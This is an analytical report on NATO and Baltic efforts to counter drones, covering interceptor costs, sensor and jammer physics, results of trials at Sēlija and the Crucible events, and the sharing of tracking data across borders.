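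A rich defender can also afford to spend more to stop each drone than a poor one can. Air Chief Marshal Sir John Stringer, NATO's deputy supreme commander in Europe, told a conference in Riga that if the 32 allies couldn't outproduce Russia in drones and munitions, "frankly we should be shot", according to the UK Defence Journal. But the allies' advantage is smaller than the size of their economies suggests, because wages and materials cost less in Russia. RBC-Ukraine's *Up to 9 million drones* reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, has said Russia's military spending, adjusted for prices, is about 85% of the EU countries' combined defence budgets.

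### Running out of missiles

In a long attack, the defender may run out of missiles well before running out of money. Admiral Vandier, the head of ACT, said in March that Russia and Iran make hundreds of Shaheds for every AIM-120 or AIM-9, the two air-to-air missiles that allied fighters commonly carry. He said doubling or tripling missile output would not close that gap, according to Defense News (2026).

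In a second hypothetical case, a defender has 2,000 missiles in stock and receives 600 new ones a year, the Kyiv Independent's figure for American production of Patriot missiles. The attacker sends 100 drones a day. If 90% of missiles hit, the defender needs about 111 a day to shoot down every drone, while the factory delivers fewer than two, so the stock lasts about 18 days. Doubling the factory's output would make it last about seven hours longer.

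In a few weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used up interceptors that were worth billions of dollars and had taken years to produce, Ruitenberg reported. Extra money doesn't replace them quickly. Vandier said that protecting Europe with Patriot would take ten times as many batteries, and that the lead time was seven years. He said of refilling Patriot missile stocks, "it's a complex weapon. So it will take some time", in Ukrinform's *West underestimates scale and volume of ballistic missile production, says NATO admiral*. In November, with Russia attacking Ukraine's power grid, the Ukrainian foreign minister was urging the United States to deliver interceptors faster, Irish (2026) reported in *Ukraine urges US to speed up interceptor deliveries*.

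Air defence missiles are scarce, so price isn't the only reason to save them. A Patriot missile fired at a drone is no longer available against a ballistic missile, which a small interceptor drone can't stop. A defender would therefore have good reason to use interceptor drones against other drones even if both weapons cost the same per kill.

Cheap counter-drone equipment can also run short. A NATO official at Baltic Trust 2025 said that industry lacked the capacity for massive orders, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NATO gearing up “to help CUAS industry*. Stockpiling the equipment in advance is also risky, because designs age quickly. Nikolaus Lang of the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, told Euronews (2026) that it was hard to buy millions of drones that would be obsolete in 12 months. Germany's defence ministry prefers flexible production capacity to a store of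 outdated equipment, according to Defence Matters. But someone has to build that capacity before an attack and pay for it while it is mostly idle.

### Nine million drones a year

The headline of Cazalet's report from FUSE refers to "destroying 9 million drones a year". That number may come from Kubilius, who said in March 2026 that Russia was "ready to use between seven and nine million drones in 2026", according to RBC-Ukraine.

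If so, the figure is a forecast of how many drones of all kinds Russia might use in a year, and very few of them would be Shaheds. Russia launched 232 drones at Ukraine on the night of the Galați strike. Launching that many every night for a year would take about 85,000 drones, less than 1% of nine million. Most of the rest would have to be small drones, mainly FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers by video, typically over a few tens of kilometres at most. Ukraine's output has a similar mix. It planned to build 7 million drones in 2026, after at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts the country's capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million a year. Latvia would face drones in such numbers only if there were fighting on or near its territory.

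The forecast also looks high. Ukrainian intelligence has estimated that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar. To reach even seven million, Russia would have to make almost four times 1.8 million or import the difference. However, the forecast and the Ukrainian estimate may count different things.

Shooting down nine million drones a year at the hypothetical $10,000 each would cost $90 billion, about twice NATO's whole five-year pledge for counter-drone equipment. This assumes that defenders have to shoot down every drone, but many crash, miss or lose their radio link to jamming, and nets can stop some of the small ones.

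### What interceptors cost Ukraine

Ukraine has the most experience with cheap interceptors, and more than 20 companies build them. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that the country made 100,000 in 2025 and that more than 60% of their missions succeed. It also reports that shooting down a Shahed with one costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile.

These claims are plausible given the published prices. At $2,500 to $6,000 per interceptor and a 60% success rate, a kill costs about $4,200 to $10,000. An IRIS-T missile costs at least 45 times as much, so the council's ratio is, if anything, low. It may include more than the interceptor itself. The success rate is less certain, because the council does not define a mission. If it left out launches in which the interceptor never found its target, the rate per launch would be lower, and a government with an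 arms industry to promote has a reason to choose the definition that gives a higher rate. But even at 30%, the most expensive of these interceptors would cost $20,000 per kill, less than a $35,000 drone.

Less reliable figures for 2026 suggest that output is growing fast. Robotics Press' *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry for the claim that deliveries from January to April were double those in all of 2025, and gives a price of only $1,000 to $2,500 per interceptor. It reports that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March. That is over 1,000 a day, more than four times the number Russia launched on the night of the Galați strike. Unless the total is inflated, most of these must have been small reconnaissance or attack drones, and the cost of stopping those is a poor guide to the cost of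 stopping a Shahed.

DroneXL identified Ukraine's bottleneck in 2025 as ground control stations, radars and AI guidance, not the interceptors themselves. Ukraine can spread the cost of this equipment over thousands of kills, and its crews get practice almost every night. A Shahed on its way to Kyiv or Lviv may spend hours over Ukrainian territory, which gives several teams a chance to shoot it down. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, so its crews have no airliners to avoid.

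Latvia has few drones to shoot at, little territorial depth and regular passenger traffic. Its crews work under peacetime rules, and falling debris is harder to justify when a stray drone might otherwise land in a forest. UNITED24 Media notes that Western labour and materials are more expensive, so interceptors may also cost more in Latvia. Allies remain interested despite these problems. *NATO's drone problem* (Urbancik, 2026) reports that Vandier called interceptors that ram their targets one of the most "promising" options for Europe, and that Poland and Romania have deployed an American system, Merops.

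Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Serhii Boiev, has set a goal of intercepting 95% of targets, as quoted by NATO Allied Command Transformation. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, three attempts let about 6% of the drones through, so defenders would need time and interceptors for a fourth to reach that goal.

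## How well do the counter-drone systems work?

A cheap interceptor is good value only if it hits often enough, and there are few public figures on how often the equipment in the Latvian trials hit its targets. The most detailed account covers one day at Sēlija in May 2026, when interceptor drones from three companies hit their targets in four of six reported attempts. Accounts of the other events mostly mention one or two interceptions, or describe how well equipment from different makers worked together. Results depend heavily on the conditions of each attempt, because every sensor and effector works well against some drones and badly against others.

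### What each sensor detects

Radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives how fast it is approaching or moving away. Radar covers a wide area, at night and through cloud. But drones are small, and an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the object and the echo spreads out on its way back. If a drone reflects a hundredth as much energy as a light aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 60 kilometres would detect the drone at only about 19 (the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2).

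A low-flying drone can also stay below the radar's horizon. Over flat, open ground, a radar can see about 4.1 × (√*r* + √*h*) kilometres, where *r* and *h* are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast can therefore see an airliner at 10,000 metres from more than 400 kilometres away, but a drone at 50 metres from only 42 kilometres. Forest shortens the range further. At the Baltic Trust exercise in August, SPX Communication Technologies raised the sensors of its BlackTalon system to see over pines more than 30 metres tall, according to Unmanned Airspace's *BlackTalon C-UAS tested at NATO layered air defence exercise* (2026). Stray drones do fly this low. One of the Ukrainian drones that went off course on 25 March hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia, as the Warsaw research institute OSW reported in *The Baltic states respond to incidents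 involving Ukrainian drones* (2026).

Birds are also a problem because many are about as large and fast as a small drone. Radar software often filters out slow objects to remove echoes from swaying trees and road traffic, but this can also remove slow drones.

Radio-frequency receivers detect drones without transmitting anything themselves. They pick up the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot, such as steering commands and video, and can often identify the model from the signal pattern. One receiver gives the drone's direction, and two in different places give its position, where the directions cross. Sometimes they can also locate the pilot. They cannot detect a drone that emits no radio signals. A Shahed on a preprogrammed route may emit none, and some FPV drones trail an optical fibre that carries the commands and video instead.

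Microphones can detect a drone's engine noise, and if several are spaced apart, small differences in when the sound reaches each one show its direction. They are cheap and can detect a drone behind trees, but their range is seldom more than a few kilometres, and less in wind or near a busy road. Sound also takes about nine seconds to travel three kilometres, and in that time a drone at 180 kilometres an hour moves about 440 metres. Microphones are therefore better for raising an alarm than for aiming a weapon.

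Ordinary and thermal cameras are the best way to identify an object, as long as they are pointed at it. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, taken with a lens that covers 60 degrees, a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan five kilometres away appears as a single pixel. With a lens that covers only two degrees, the drone is 27 pixels wide, enough to make out a shape, but the camera sees so little of the sky that the operator needs a radar or microphone to work out where to point it. Fog and low cloud block the view of ordinary cameras and usually thermal ones too.

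A preprogrammed drone that flies low on a foggy, windy night is hard for all four types of sensor to detect. In most other conditions at least one of them works, which is why they are combined.

### What each effector can do

A jammer drowns out the radio signals that a drone needs for steering or satellite navigation. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre away from it, the jamming signal reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the pilot's. Jammers can affect several drones at once and need no ammunition. But they don't stop drones that steer by camera or through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone that does lose its signals may crash, circle or wander off, possibly into a neighbouring country. Jamming can also disrupt friendly radios and airliners' navigation.

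Guns have to fire ahead of a moving drone. A shell may need two and a half seconds to cover two kilometres, and a drone at 180 kilometres an hour moves 125 metres in that time. Modern anti-aircraft guns use radar to calculate how far ahead to aim and fire shells that burst near the target, so a close miss can be enough. Soldiers in Ukraine also use shotguns, which work only at very short range. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Lithuania tests firearms, Swedish missiles against high-speed drones*, reported that some Western forces had become curious about such light weapons. With any of these guns, ammunition that misses falls to the ground.

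Missiles are fast and have a long range, so they can still catch a drone that defenders detected late. But most home in on the target's radar echo or heat, and a small drone with a small engine produces little of either. Missiles are also too scarce to use against every drone.

Interceptor drones are cheap and accurate enough for small targets, but they are not much faster than the drones they chase. An interceptor flying at 250 kilometres an hour that started five kilometres behind a drone flying at 180 would need more than four minutes to catch it, and the drone would cover another 13 kilometres in that time. If the interceptor started five kilometres ahead and flew towards the drone, it would need 42 seconds. Early warning therefore matters more for an interceptor drone than for a missile. The same interceptor could hit a jet-powered drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour only from ahead,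 and it would get one pass. Several companies are building faster interceptors. Ruitenberg reported that the German company JetDrones brought two jet-powered models to Sēlija in May.

Crews can also recall an interceptor drone after launch, which they can't do with a shell or most missiles. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Belgium buys drone-on-drone tech made in Latvia* that operators of Blaze, the interceptor that Origin Robotics makes for Latvia's mobile teams, can call off an attack and order the drone home, and that it can neutralise itself if something goes wrong.

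### Where AI comes in

Counter-drone systems use AI mainly to classify a contact, to keep track of it and to guide an interceptor in its last seconds.

Classification software learns from recorded examples. It might compare the flicker that spinning propellers add to a radar echo with the slower beat of a bird's wings, or compare an engine's sound with recordings of known engines. When drones are rare, even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a radar records 1,000 small contacts in a night, of which one is a drone and the rest are mostly birds. If the software recognises 95% of drones and mistakes 1% of everything else for a drone, it will raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. A crew that gets ten false alarms every night may be slow to react to the real one. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% would leave about two alarms, one of them false. On a quiet border, that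 would help more than recognising 99% of drones instead of 95%. The software also tends to do worse on drones or weather missing from its training data.

Tracking means matching each new reading to a known object and estimating where that object is now. If a drone flies at 50 metres a second and the radar updates every two seconds, the next echo should be 100 metres further on. If it is 130 metres further on, the software estimates a position in between. Giving the echo a weight of 0.4 puts the drone at 112 metres (100 + 0.4 × 30). The Kalman filter, a standard method since the 1960s, recalculates this weight at each step from the expected errors of the prediction and the sensor. None of this requires modern AI, but learned software helps more when two drones cross paths or one disappears behind trees, because it can compare what each looked like before and after.

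In the final approach, a radar position that is off by 20 metres is too coarse for a small warhead, so the interceptor switches to its own camera. Many missiles use a rule called proportional navigation, which also suits drones. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The interceptor therefore steers to stop that direction from turning, with a sideways acceleration of

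*a* = *N* × *v* × *ω*,

where *v* is the closing speed, *ω* is the rate at which the direction turns, in radians per second, and *N* is a constant, usually between three and five. At a closing speed of 40 metres a second and a turn of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) a second, an *N* of three gives six metres per second squared, a moderate manoeuvre for a fast drone. AI vision software has to find the target in each camera frame so that *ω* can be measured at all. This is easiest against a plain sky and harder when the target drops below the treeline. Because the camera and software are on board, the approach can continue if jamming cuts the link to the operator, though a system that needs the operator's consent to detonate still needs a link.

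Blaze uses radar to detect a target and computer vision to close in on it and follow it, and an operator decides whether to set off the fragmentation warhead. Origin demonstrated this at Sēlija with the Estonian company Defsecintel, whose radar guided Blaze into position behind a target drone without satellite navigation. AI then offered the operator a choice of targets, according to Fiorenza in *Origin and Defsecintel hold Baltic Drone Wall demonstration in Latvia*. Blaze made four approaches and broke off each one as planned, to show that an operator can abort 20 metres from the target and get the interceptor back intact. The target was a fifth smaller than a real one, which made it harder to detect. The demonstration is good evidence that the guidance can bring Blaze close to a cooperative target, but little evidence that Blaze can hit one, since it could easily miss in the last 20 metres.

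### Two layers with the same blind spot

In a layered defence, each kind of system can stop drones that another kind has missed. Suppose that 100 drones approach a town and jammers stop 70% of them, leaving 30. If interceptors then stop 60% of those 30, 12 get through. For success rates *p* and *q*, the share that gets through is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), in this case 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the layers are independent, meaning that a drone that gets past the jammers is no harder for the interceptors to stop than any other drone. Layers that rely on the same sensors may not be independent. Suppose that trees hide 20 of the 100 drones from the only radar, and that both the jammer and interceptor crews act only on what the radar shows. Tested separately, the jammers stop 70 drones in 100 and the interceptors 60. All of these are among the 80 visible drones, so the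 jammers stop 87.5% of the visible drones and the interceptors 75%. Used together, they let through an average of 2.5 visible drones (80 × 0.125 × 0.25) and all 20 hidden ones. The total is 22.5, nearly twice the 12 expected from multiplying the original rates.

More weapons would hardly help this town. A third layer as good as the interceptors, relying on the same radar, would reduce the total from 22.5 to 20.6. A second sensor that detected half of the drones the radar misses would reduce it to 12.8 without any new weapon. An inaccurate track can do similar damage to a missed detection because it sends every layer to the wrong place.

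Testing one product at a time would miss this weakness, because the jammers and interceptors in the example get the same scores whether or not they share a blind spot. Finding it requires testing the whole defence together, as LCI-X is meant to do.

### Hits and misses at Sēlija

The Sēlija range is one of five pilot "Innovation Ranges" that NATO created to speed up testing. The other four cover cyber security, communications and two kinds of underwater work. Sēlija opened in 2026 after about two years of clearing forest and building.

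Companies from NATO countries and Ukraine took part in the Innovation Range's first campaign, from 9 to 13 March. NATO did not report the targets, the weather, how many attempts the companies made or how many succeeded. Latvia's Ministry of Defence wrote in *NATO’s Innovation Range for uncrewed systems held in Sēlija* that the companies demonstrated and tested their products with experts from NATO countries and from Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Centre. One of the products was RDC Systems' Raven X4 interceptor, pictured in Rozouvan's *UAS and C-UAS tested at NATO Innovation Range in Latvia* (2026).

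Major Kairišs, who heads the competence centre, said the range's early testing had exposed a significant gap between what European electronic-warfare companies make and what a modern battlefield requires, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*. His centre buys drones for Latvia, so he had little reason to flatter the suppliers.

The event on 26 May was a demonstration, as Latvia's Ministry of Defence (2026) announced in *Large-scale NATO drone technology tests and the international "Drone Summit 2026"*. NATO's assistant secretary general for defence industry was in the audience. Ruitenberg described attempts by three companies. The first interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed, and its target came back unharmed, but a later attempt succeeded. The Kreuger 100, from Nordic Air Defence, hit its target on the first and third attempts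 but missed on the second. Blaze identified, approached and hit a target drone made by Temeso, another Latvian company.

Light rain reduced visibility that day. Tidey, who saw an interceptor bring down its target, also noted a strong north wind (*In Latvia’s pine forests, NATO’s drone future takes shape*, 2026). The rain makes the hits slightly more impressive and may have contributed to the misses, though Ruitenberg did not report a cause for either miss.

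In its call for companies, NATO said it planned to link sites in Latvia and Finland for the next trials, from 1 to 10 June, through a laboratory in the Finnish town of Riihimäki. ACT's account of the event describes only the Finnish part and gives no hit or miss results for either country.

### The Crucible events

The June event was part of ACT's "Crucible" series of LCI-X trials. The first was held in April at Capu Midia on Romania's Black Sea coast. About 500 people brought some 215 systems to an area 2.5 kilometres across, including radars, acoustic and radio-frequency detectors, jammers and weapons. Some target drones flew in patterns over the sea to simulate a swarm. ACT's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026) mentions small drones audible overhead "until a successful interception brought sudden silence", but does not report how many the defenders stopped or missed, or in what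 weather.

Real jamming and spoofing affected the area near Oulu, Finland, where Crucible 2 linked separate counter-drone cells. This made conditions more realistic than those on a quiet range, and the series' director, Captain Joe Pisoni, said the team used it "to our advantage" to see how systems performed under pressure. ACT's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) calls companies' growing willingness to work together one of the most encouraging outcomes. Such cooperation helps connect equipment, but it doesn't show how many drones the equipment can stop.

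Crucible 3 was part of Baltic Trust in Latvia from 3 to 14 August. The preceding technical test also tried interceptors against "enemy" drones in a controlled setting, and only technologies that proved interoperable there could go on to Baltic Trust, according to Unmanned Airspace. The equipment in Latvia was therefore better than a random sample of the market, at least at exchanging data. Participants tried different ways of bringing down Shahed drones, but the published accounts do not give the number of attempts or successes. NCIA evaluated detection speed, track continuity and data accuracy during the exercise, but its account gives no figures for them. Attendance is also uncertain, as *JATEC’s Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives more than 1,000 participants, compared with the figure of about 650 reported earlier.

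Crucible 4, the counter-drone part of the October trials, included tests of sensors and effectors, according to nra.lv's *Latvijas poligonos eksperimentē ar jaunākajām NATO militārajām tehnoloģijām* (2026). Cazalet's photograph of an intercepted target imitating a Shahed-136 shows that at least one interception took place, but not how many attempts came before it.

| Event in 2026 | Target | Weather | Attempts | Hits | Misses | Reported by |
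|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sēlija, 9–13 March | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | NATO |
| Crucible 1, Romania, April | Target drones, some in swarm patterns | Not given | Not given | At least 1 | Not given | ACT |
| Sēlija, 26 May: Eraser | Target drone | Light rain, wind | 2 | 1 | 1 | Ruitenberg |
| Sēlija, 26 May: Kreuger 100 | Target drone | Light rain, wind | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ruitenberg |
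| Sēlija, 26 May: Blaze | Temeso target drone | Light rain, wind | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ruitenberg |
| Crucible 2, Finland, June | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | ACT |
| Crucible 3, Latvia, August | Shahed drones | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Unmanned Airspace |
| Crucible 4, Latvia, October | Imitation Shahed-136 | Unclear | At least 1 | At least 1 | Unclear | Cazalet |

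### What a hit on a range can show

Four hits in six attempts is a success rate of 67%. That is close to the 60% that Ukraine reports for its interceptor missions, but six attempts are too few for the similarity to mean much. Even if they were a random sample of one product's performance, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 22% to 96%. They actually came from three products, and Blaze's 100% success rate is based on one attempt. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would take 85 to 100 attempts with the same product. Showing with 95% confidence that a product works at least nine times out of ten would take 29 hits in a row.

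More attempts would not help if all of them were easy. The cleared part of the Sēlija range is a square two kilometres on each side, and a drone at 180 kilometres an hour crosses it in 40 seconds. The crews there know that a drone is coming, roughly when and from where, and that they won't mistake an airliner or a flock of geese for it for long. In the invented example of the drone heading for a power station, the defenders spent eight of their eleven minutes on work that this knowledge makes unnecessary, so a demonstration on the range mainly tests what they did in the last three minutes.

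Fixed flight paths let engineers compare two radars fairly, because both face the same drone on the same route. During Crucible 3, Ukrainian experts made sure that the crews playing the enemy kept strictly to their flight plans and threat profiles. They had also helped adjust the drones' flight parameters beforehand to match current fighting. But fixed paths don't reproduce the behaviour of a real enemy, who changes routes after each failure, or of a stray drone, which follows no plan.

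Latvia first used the Blaze interceptor operationally two days after FUSE ended. At 6.57 p.m. on 1 November, the military issued alerts for the Krāslava and Ludza districts after detecting an unidentified object near the Russian border, and launched a Blaze. The object left for Russia at 7.16, after about 19 minutes over Latvia, without being intercepted. Three minutes later, the military triggered the Blaze's self-destruct mechanism so that it would not fall on Russian territory, according to Militarnyi's *Latvia Uses BLAZE Interceptor Drone for First Time Against Unidentified Object* (2026). This was not necessarily a miss, because the public timeline does not include the launch time or the object's route. The interceptor may have launched too late or been too slow, or the crew may have decided not to strike.

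The hit rate is probably higher than ordinary crews would achieve, because the manufacturers' engineers were present. They know the equipment better than a conscript would and can repair it between attempts, as Eraser may have done in May. But many of the products are prototypes, and an early failure can lead to a better version within months, so the results may understate how well later versions work. A trial with trained soldiers and no engineers on site would be a better guide to what a government is buying. Baltic Trust came closer to this because allied operators used BlackTalon and three other selected systems themselves. SPX said that BlackTalon successfully combined sensor data from six other companies, but SPX sells the system, and taking part did not mean that NATO endorsed it.

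Trials against single targets also make a defence look better than it would against a swarm. Suppose two crews can each make two attempts while drones are within reach, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success. They would have a 97% chance of stopping a single drone. If ten drones arrived together, the crews would on average bring down 2.4 and let more than seven through. The swarm patterns in Romania and the swarm in the FUSE scenario addressed this problem, but a swarm trial is informative only if the organisers report how many drones flew and how many got through.

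Tests need to define a "hit", because an intercepted drone can still glide some distance and do harm. A drone that loses its engine at 1,000 metres and can glide five metres forward for every metre it drops could come down five kilometres away, well outside the cleared square at Sēlija. The target at FUSE was in a long glide after its interception. This is harmless on a range, but over a town the same hit could move the explosion from a power station to a street. The number of drones intercepted may therefore be higher than the number that did no harm, so a useful test would record where the wreckage landed.

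### Are the drones still ahead?

On the day of the May demonstrations, Kairišs said that drone technology was "a couple of steps ahead" of the means of stopping it. He pointed out that interceptors have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs only one drone to get through. Even if a defence reached Ukraine's goal of stopping 95% of drones, an attack by ten would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

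ACT's reports are more encouraging. Between April and August, the Crucible trials went from making the equipment in one cell work together to connecting cells across military units and to NATO's command systems. This is fast for a military alliance, and the hidden drones example shows how better connections could stop more drones without better weapons. But these reports describe progress in integration, while Kairišs was talking about a contest with an opponent who also improves, so defenders can get better every three months and still fall behind.

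Ukraine's experience fits both views. Its interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March, a monthly record, according to the country's defence minister in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). But a record can reflect a larger attack as well as a better defence. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine shot down 2300 Russian targets in a month* reports that interceptor sorties and successes both nearly doubled within a month. If so, the success rate stayed about the same, and the growth came from launching more interceptors. Holding the rate steady may itself be an achievement, because Russia was modernising its drones at the same time.

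To find out whether NATO's defences are catching up with Russian drones, ACT would have to fly the same kinds of target at successive Crucibles, update the targets as those drones change, and publish the share stopped each time. ACT already calls the Romanian event a baseline for later ones. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter drone problem* reported that NATO has drawn up nine use cases for counter-drone equipment and is trying to match companies' products to them. NATO could therefore report a separate success rate for each use case. NCIA's measurements from August could supply the first figures for detection and tracking.

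## How can different countries' sensors and weapons be connected?

In the example of the drones hidden by trees, a second sensor helped the town more than a third set of weapons did. Near a border, a suitable second sensor may already exist but belong to a neighbouring country. A physical connection alone is not enough to get its readings to the town's defenders, because the two countries' C2 systems may record a drone's position in different formats and run on networks with different security levels. Each government also has its own rules on which data its forces may pass on.

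*Interoperability at the Edge*, by the software company Hadean, shows the variety of formats. NATO forces use the Link 16 data link to exchange combat data in real time. Cursor on Target is a lightweight text format for sharing positions, OTH-T Gold carries tracks of objects beyond the line of sight, and C2SIM carries orders and reports between command-and-control systems and simulations. All four can describe a moving object, but a program written for one can't read the others without a converter.

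Without a converter, an operator reads one screen and types the information into another, which soldiers call the "swivel chair". A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres during each minute of typing. The US Army and its foreign partners in the Pacific have the same problem. In October, Williams (2026) reported in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* that they were only "moving closer" to a system with a single screen.

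### One track, two countries

If microphones detect a drone flying north over Lithuania at three kilometres a minute, 15 kilometres from the Latvian border, it will cross in five minutes. In *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026), Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO deputy chief of staff, described a similar case and named four steps: deciding what happens to the raw data, processing it, passing it to the neighbouring country and responding quickly enough.

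The Lithuanian software turns the sound into a position and opens a track, a running record of one object's position, course and identity. The software waits 20 seconds for a second reading, to avoid mistaking a tractor for a drone, and the drone flies one kilometre in that time. The track then has to leave the Lithuanian military network. If an officer must approve its release and takes two minutes, the drone is eight kilometres from the border when Latvia receives the first message. If a rule agreed in advance allows such tracks to be released automatically, Latvia receives the message when the drone is 14 kilometres from the border.

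The radio link may then fail for half a minute. If the Latvian display keeps showing the last position without marking it as old, it will mislead the crew more than an empty screen would, because they will look for the drone 1.5 kilometres behind where it is.

Near the border, a Latvian radar detects the same drone and starts its own track. If the software does not match the Lithuanian and Latvian tracks, the display shows two drones. The crew may launch two interceptors, or shoot the drone down and keep searching for a second one that does not exist. The opposite error is more dangerous. If two drones fly close together and the software merges them into one track, the second drone disappears from the display and the crew does not launch an interceptor at it.

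A track can also be lost when responsibility for it passes from one country to another. The Lithuanian system deletes the track once the drone leaves the range of its microphones, which works if Latvia is already tracking the drone. But if trees hide the drone from the Latvian radar for another minute, neither country has a track. The first country should therefore keep its track until the second confirms that it has the drone.

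### From two readings to one position

Before software can combine data from different sensors, it has to align their clocks and coordinates. A radar measures distance and direction from its own position, so the software needs to know exactly where the radar is and which way is north. If the radar's north is off by one degree, a drone 30 kilometres away appears more than 500 metres from its true position. If two sensors' clocks differ by half a second, a drone flying at 50 metres per second gains another 25 metres of error. Many systems take their time from navigation satellites, so the jamming that sends drones off course can eventually disturb the defenders' clocks too.

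The software then has to match readings that come from the same object. Suppose one sensor has a typical position error of 100 metres and another 50 metres (standard deviations, measured along one line on the map). If the errors are independent, two readings of the same drone will typically differ by √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The software might therefore treat readings up to three times that distance apart, about 335 metres, as the same object and any further apart as different objects. This works for a single drone, but for a swarm whose members fly 200 metres apart, the software also has to compare speed, course and any data from each sensor on the type of drone.

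Only after this does it combine the readings. Let *w* be the weight of the first reading and 1 − *w* the weight of the second. With independent errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the error *σ* of the combined position follows from

*σ*² = *w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂².

This is smallest when *w* = *σ*₂² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²). For errors of 100 and 50 metres, the first reading gets a weight of 2,500 / 12,500, or 0.2, and the second gets 0.8. The combined error is √(0.04 × 10,000 + 0.64 × 2,500), or about 45 metres.

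The gain over the better sensor's 50 metres is modest and depends on correct weights. A simple average of the two readings would have an error of about 56 metres, which is worse than using the better sensor alone. Each sensor therefore has to report its accuracy as well as the drone's position. Fusion also helps to identify the drone.

Delay can wipe out the gain. A drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 200 metres in four seconds. If the more accurate reading arrives that late and the software treats it as current, the combined position is off by 160 metres (0.8 × 200), on top of the ordinary errors. If the message includes the time of measurement, the software can move the position forward along the drone's course. If the speed estimate is wrong by five metres a second, the remaining error is only 20 metres. But the correction assumes that the drone flew straight. If it made a sharp right-angle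 turn just after the measurement, the prediction would be off by about 280 metres.

In a network of allies, the same reading may reach a command post by several routes, a problem that a single country can more easily avoid. Suppose that ten copies of a reading with a 100-metre error arrive through different headquarters, and the software treats them as readings from ten independent sensors. When it combines them with one reading that has a 50-metre error, it calculates an error of about 27 metres. The true error is about 73 metres, worse than that of the 50-metre reading alone, because the copies give the less accurate reading more weight but contain no new information. To prevent this, every reading needs a label that stays with it through each transfer and shows which sensor made it and when.

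### What DiBaX tested

All of this depends on messages getting through, which DiBaX has mainly focused on since it began. In 2025 it tested 15 uses of the technology, up from two in its early days, according to Resilience Media's *NATO test drives a new digital backbone*. NATO Allied Command Transformation reported that more than 300 technical participants worked at Ādaži or joined remotely from other allied countries.

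The network combined 5G with satellites in low orbit. A private 5G network can connect many devices around a mast and carry video as well as short messages. ACT installed commercially available 5G kits, adapted for military use, on army vehicles for the first time. Satellites can link places that no mast reaches. A signal relayed by a satellite 550 kilometres up travels for about four thousandths of a second, compared with roughly a quarter of a second through a geostationary satellite 36,000 kilometres up. A drone moves only 12 metres in a quarter of a second, and an officer who takes two minutes to release a track adds 480 times as much delay. For tracking drones, the satellites' coverage and capacity therefore matter more than their signal delay.

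In one 2025 trial, participants flew drones between Estonia and Latvia, handing over control during the flight and working through flight permissions, airspace management and data sharing. Another trial paired a civilian airship with a long-range Latvian drone to simulate one Baltic country lending surveillance to another. These were friendly aircraft with a known route, so the handovers were easier than they would be for a hostile drone. But participants had to deal with the legal and procedural requirements for crossing a border, which would not come up in a network test on one range.

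The airship probably came from Kelluu, a Finnish company on LMT's list of participants. TWZ's *Bus-Sized Uncrewed Airship Being Tested By NATO As Maritime Surveillance Platform* had also announced that Kelluu would take part. Kelluu's airships fly below the clouds and stay up for long periods, and the company told NATO DIANA's *Kelluu* (2025) that it builds them for places without satellite navigation. (DIANA is NATO's programme for supporting start-ups.)

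Airships are useful as relays because their height extends their line of sight. By the horizon formula given earlier, a 10-metre mast has a line of sight to a two-metre vehicle antenna up to about 19 kilometres away over flat ground, compared with about 77 kilometres for an airship at 300 metres. But the same height puts the airship in view of distant jammers. Its signal is also easier to jam when it is far from the vehicles it serves. If a vehicle is two kilometres from a 5G mast and 20 kilometres from a jammer, the jammer needs about 100 times the mast's power to match the mast's signal at the vehicle. If the vehicle instead depends on an airship 20 kilometres away, the jammer needs no more power than the airship. Directional antennas can make jamming harder, but a relay that covers a wide area will usually be easier to jam than a nearby mast.

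NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) reported that companies in the 2024 edition demonstrated equipment while interference denied them GPS. For 2025, ACT described sharing data "in contested conditions" as an aim, and wrote that the team had validated the 5G kits' adaptations for such conditions. It did not report how strong the interference was, how many messages got through or how late they arrived. ArcticToday's *Kelluu’s persistent autonomy awarded by NATO LANDCOM* describes Kelluu's airships as hardened against electronic warfare and mentions flights in three other military events in 2025. However, this is a company's description of its own product, and taking part in an exercise is weak evidence of resistance to jamming.

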